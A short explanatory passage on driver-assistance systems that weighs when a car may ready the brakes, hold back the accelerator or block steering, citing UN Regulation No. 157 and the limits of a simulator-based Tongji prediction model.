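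Readying the brakes easily meets that standard, because the driver will hardly notice if the car does it needlessly. Holding back the accelerator usually meets it too, but not when the driver needs to speed up to clear a gap. Blocking the steering is the hardest to justify, because a mistake can cause the crash the driver was steering to avoid. UN Regulation No. 157 nevertheless allows blocking in some cases.

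The prediction also depends on how accurately the car senses the road. The Tongji model used positions recorded by a simulator, which had none of the errors of a real camera or radar. A failed sensor could cause a false correction, just as it could cause a false arrow on a display. A driver who checks the mirror can ignore the arrow but has to overpower the correction.
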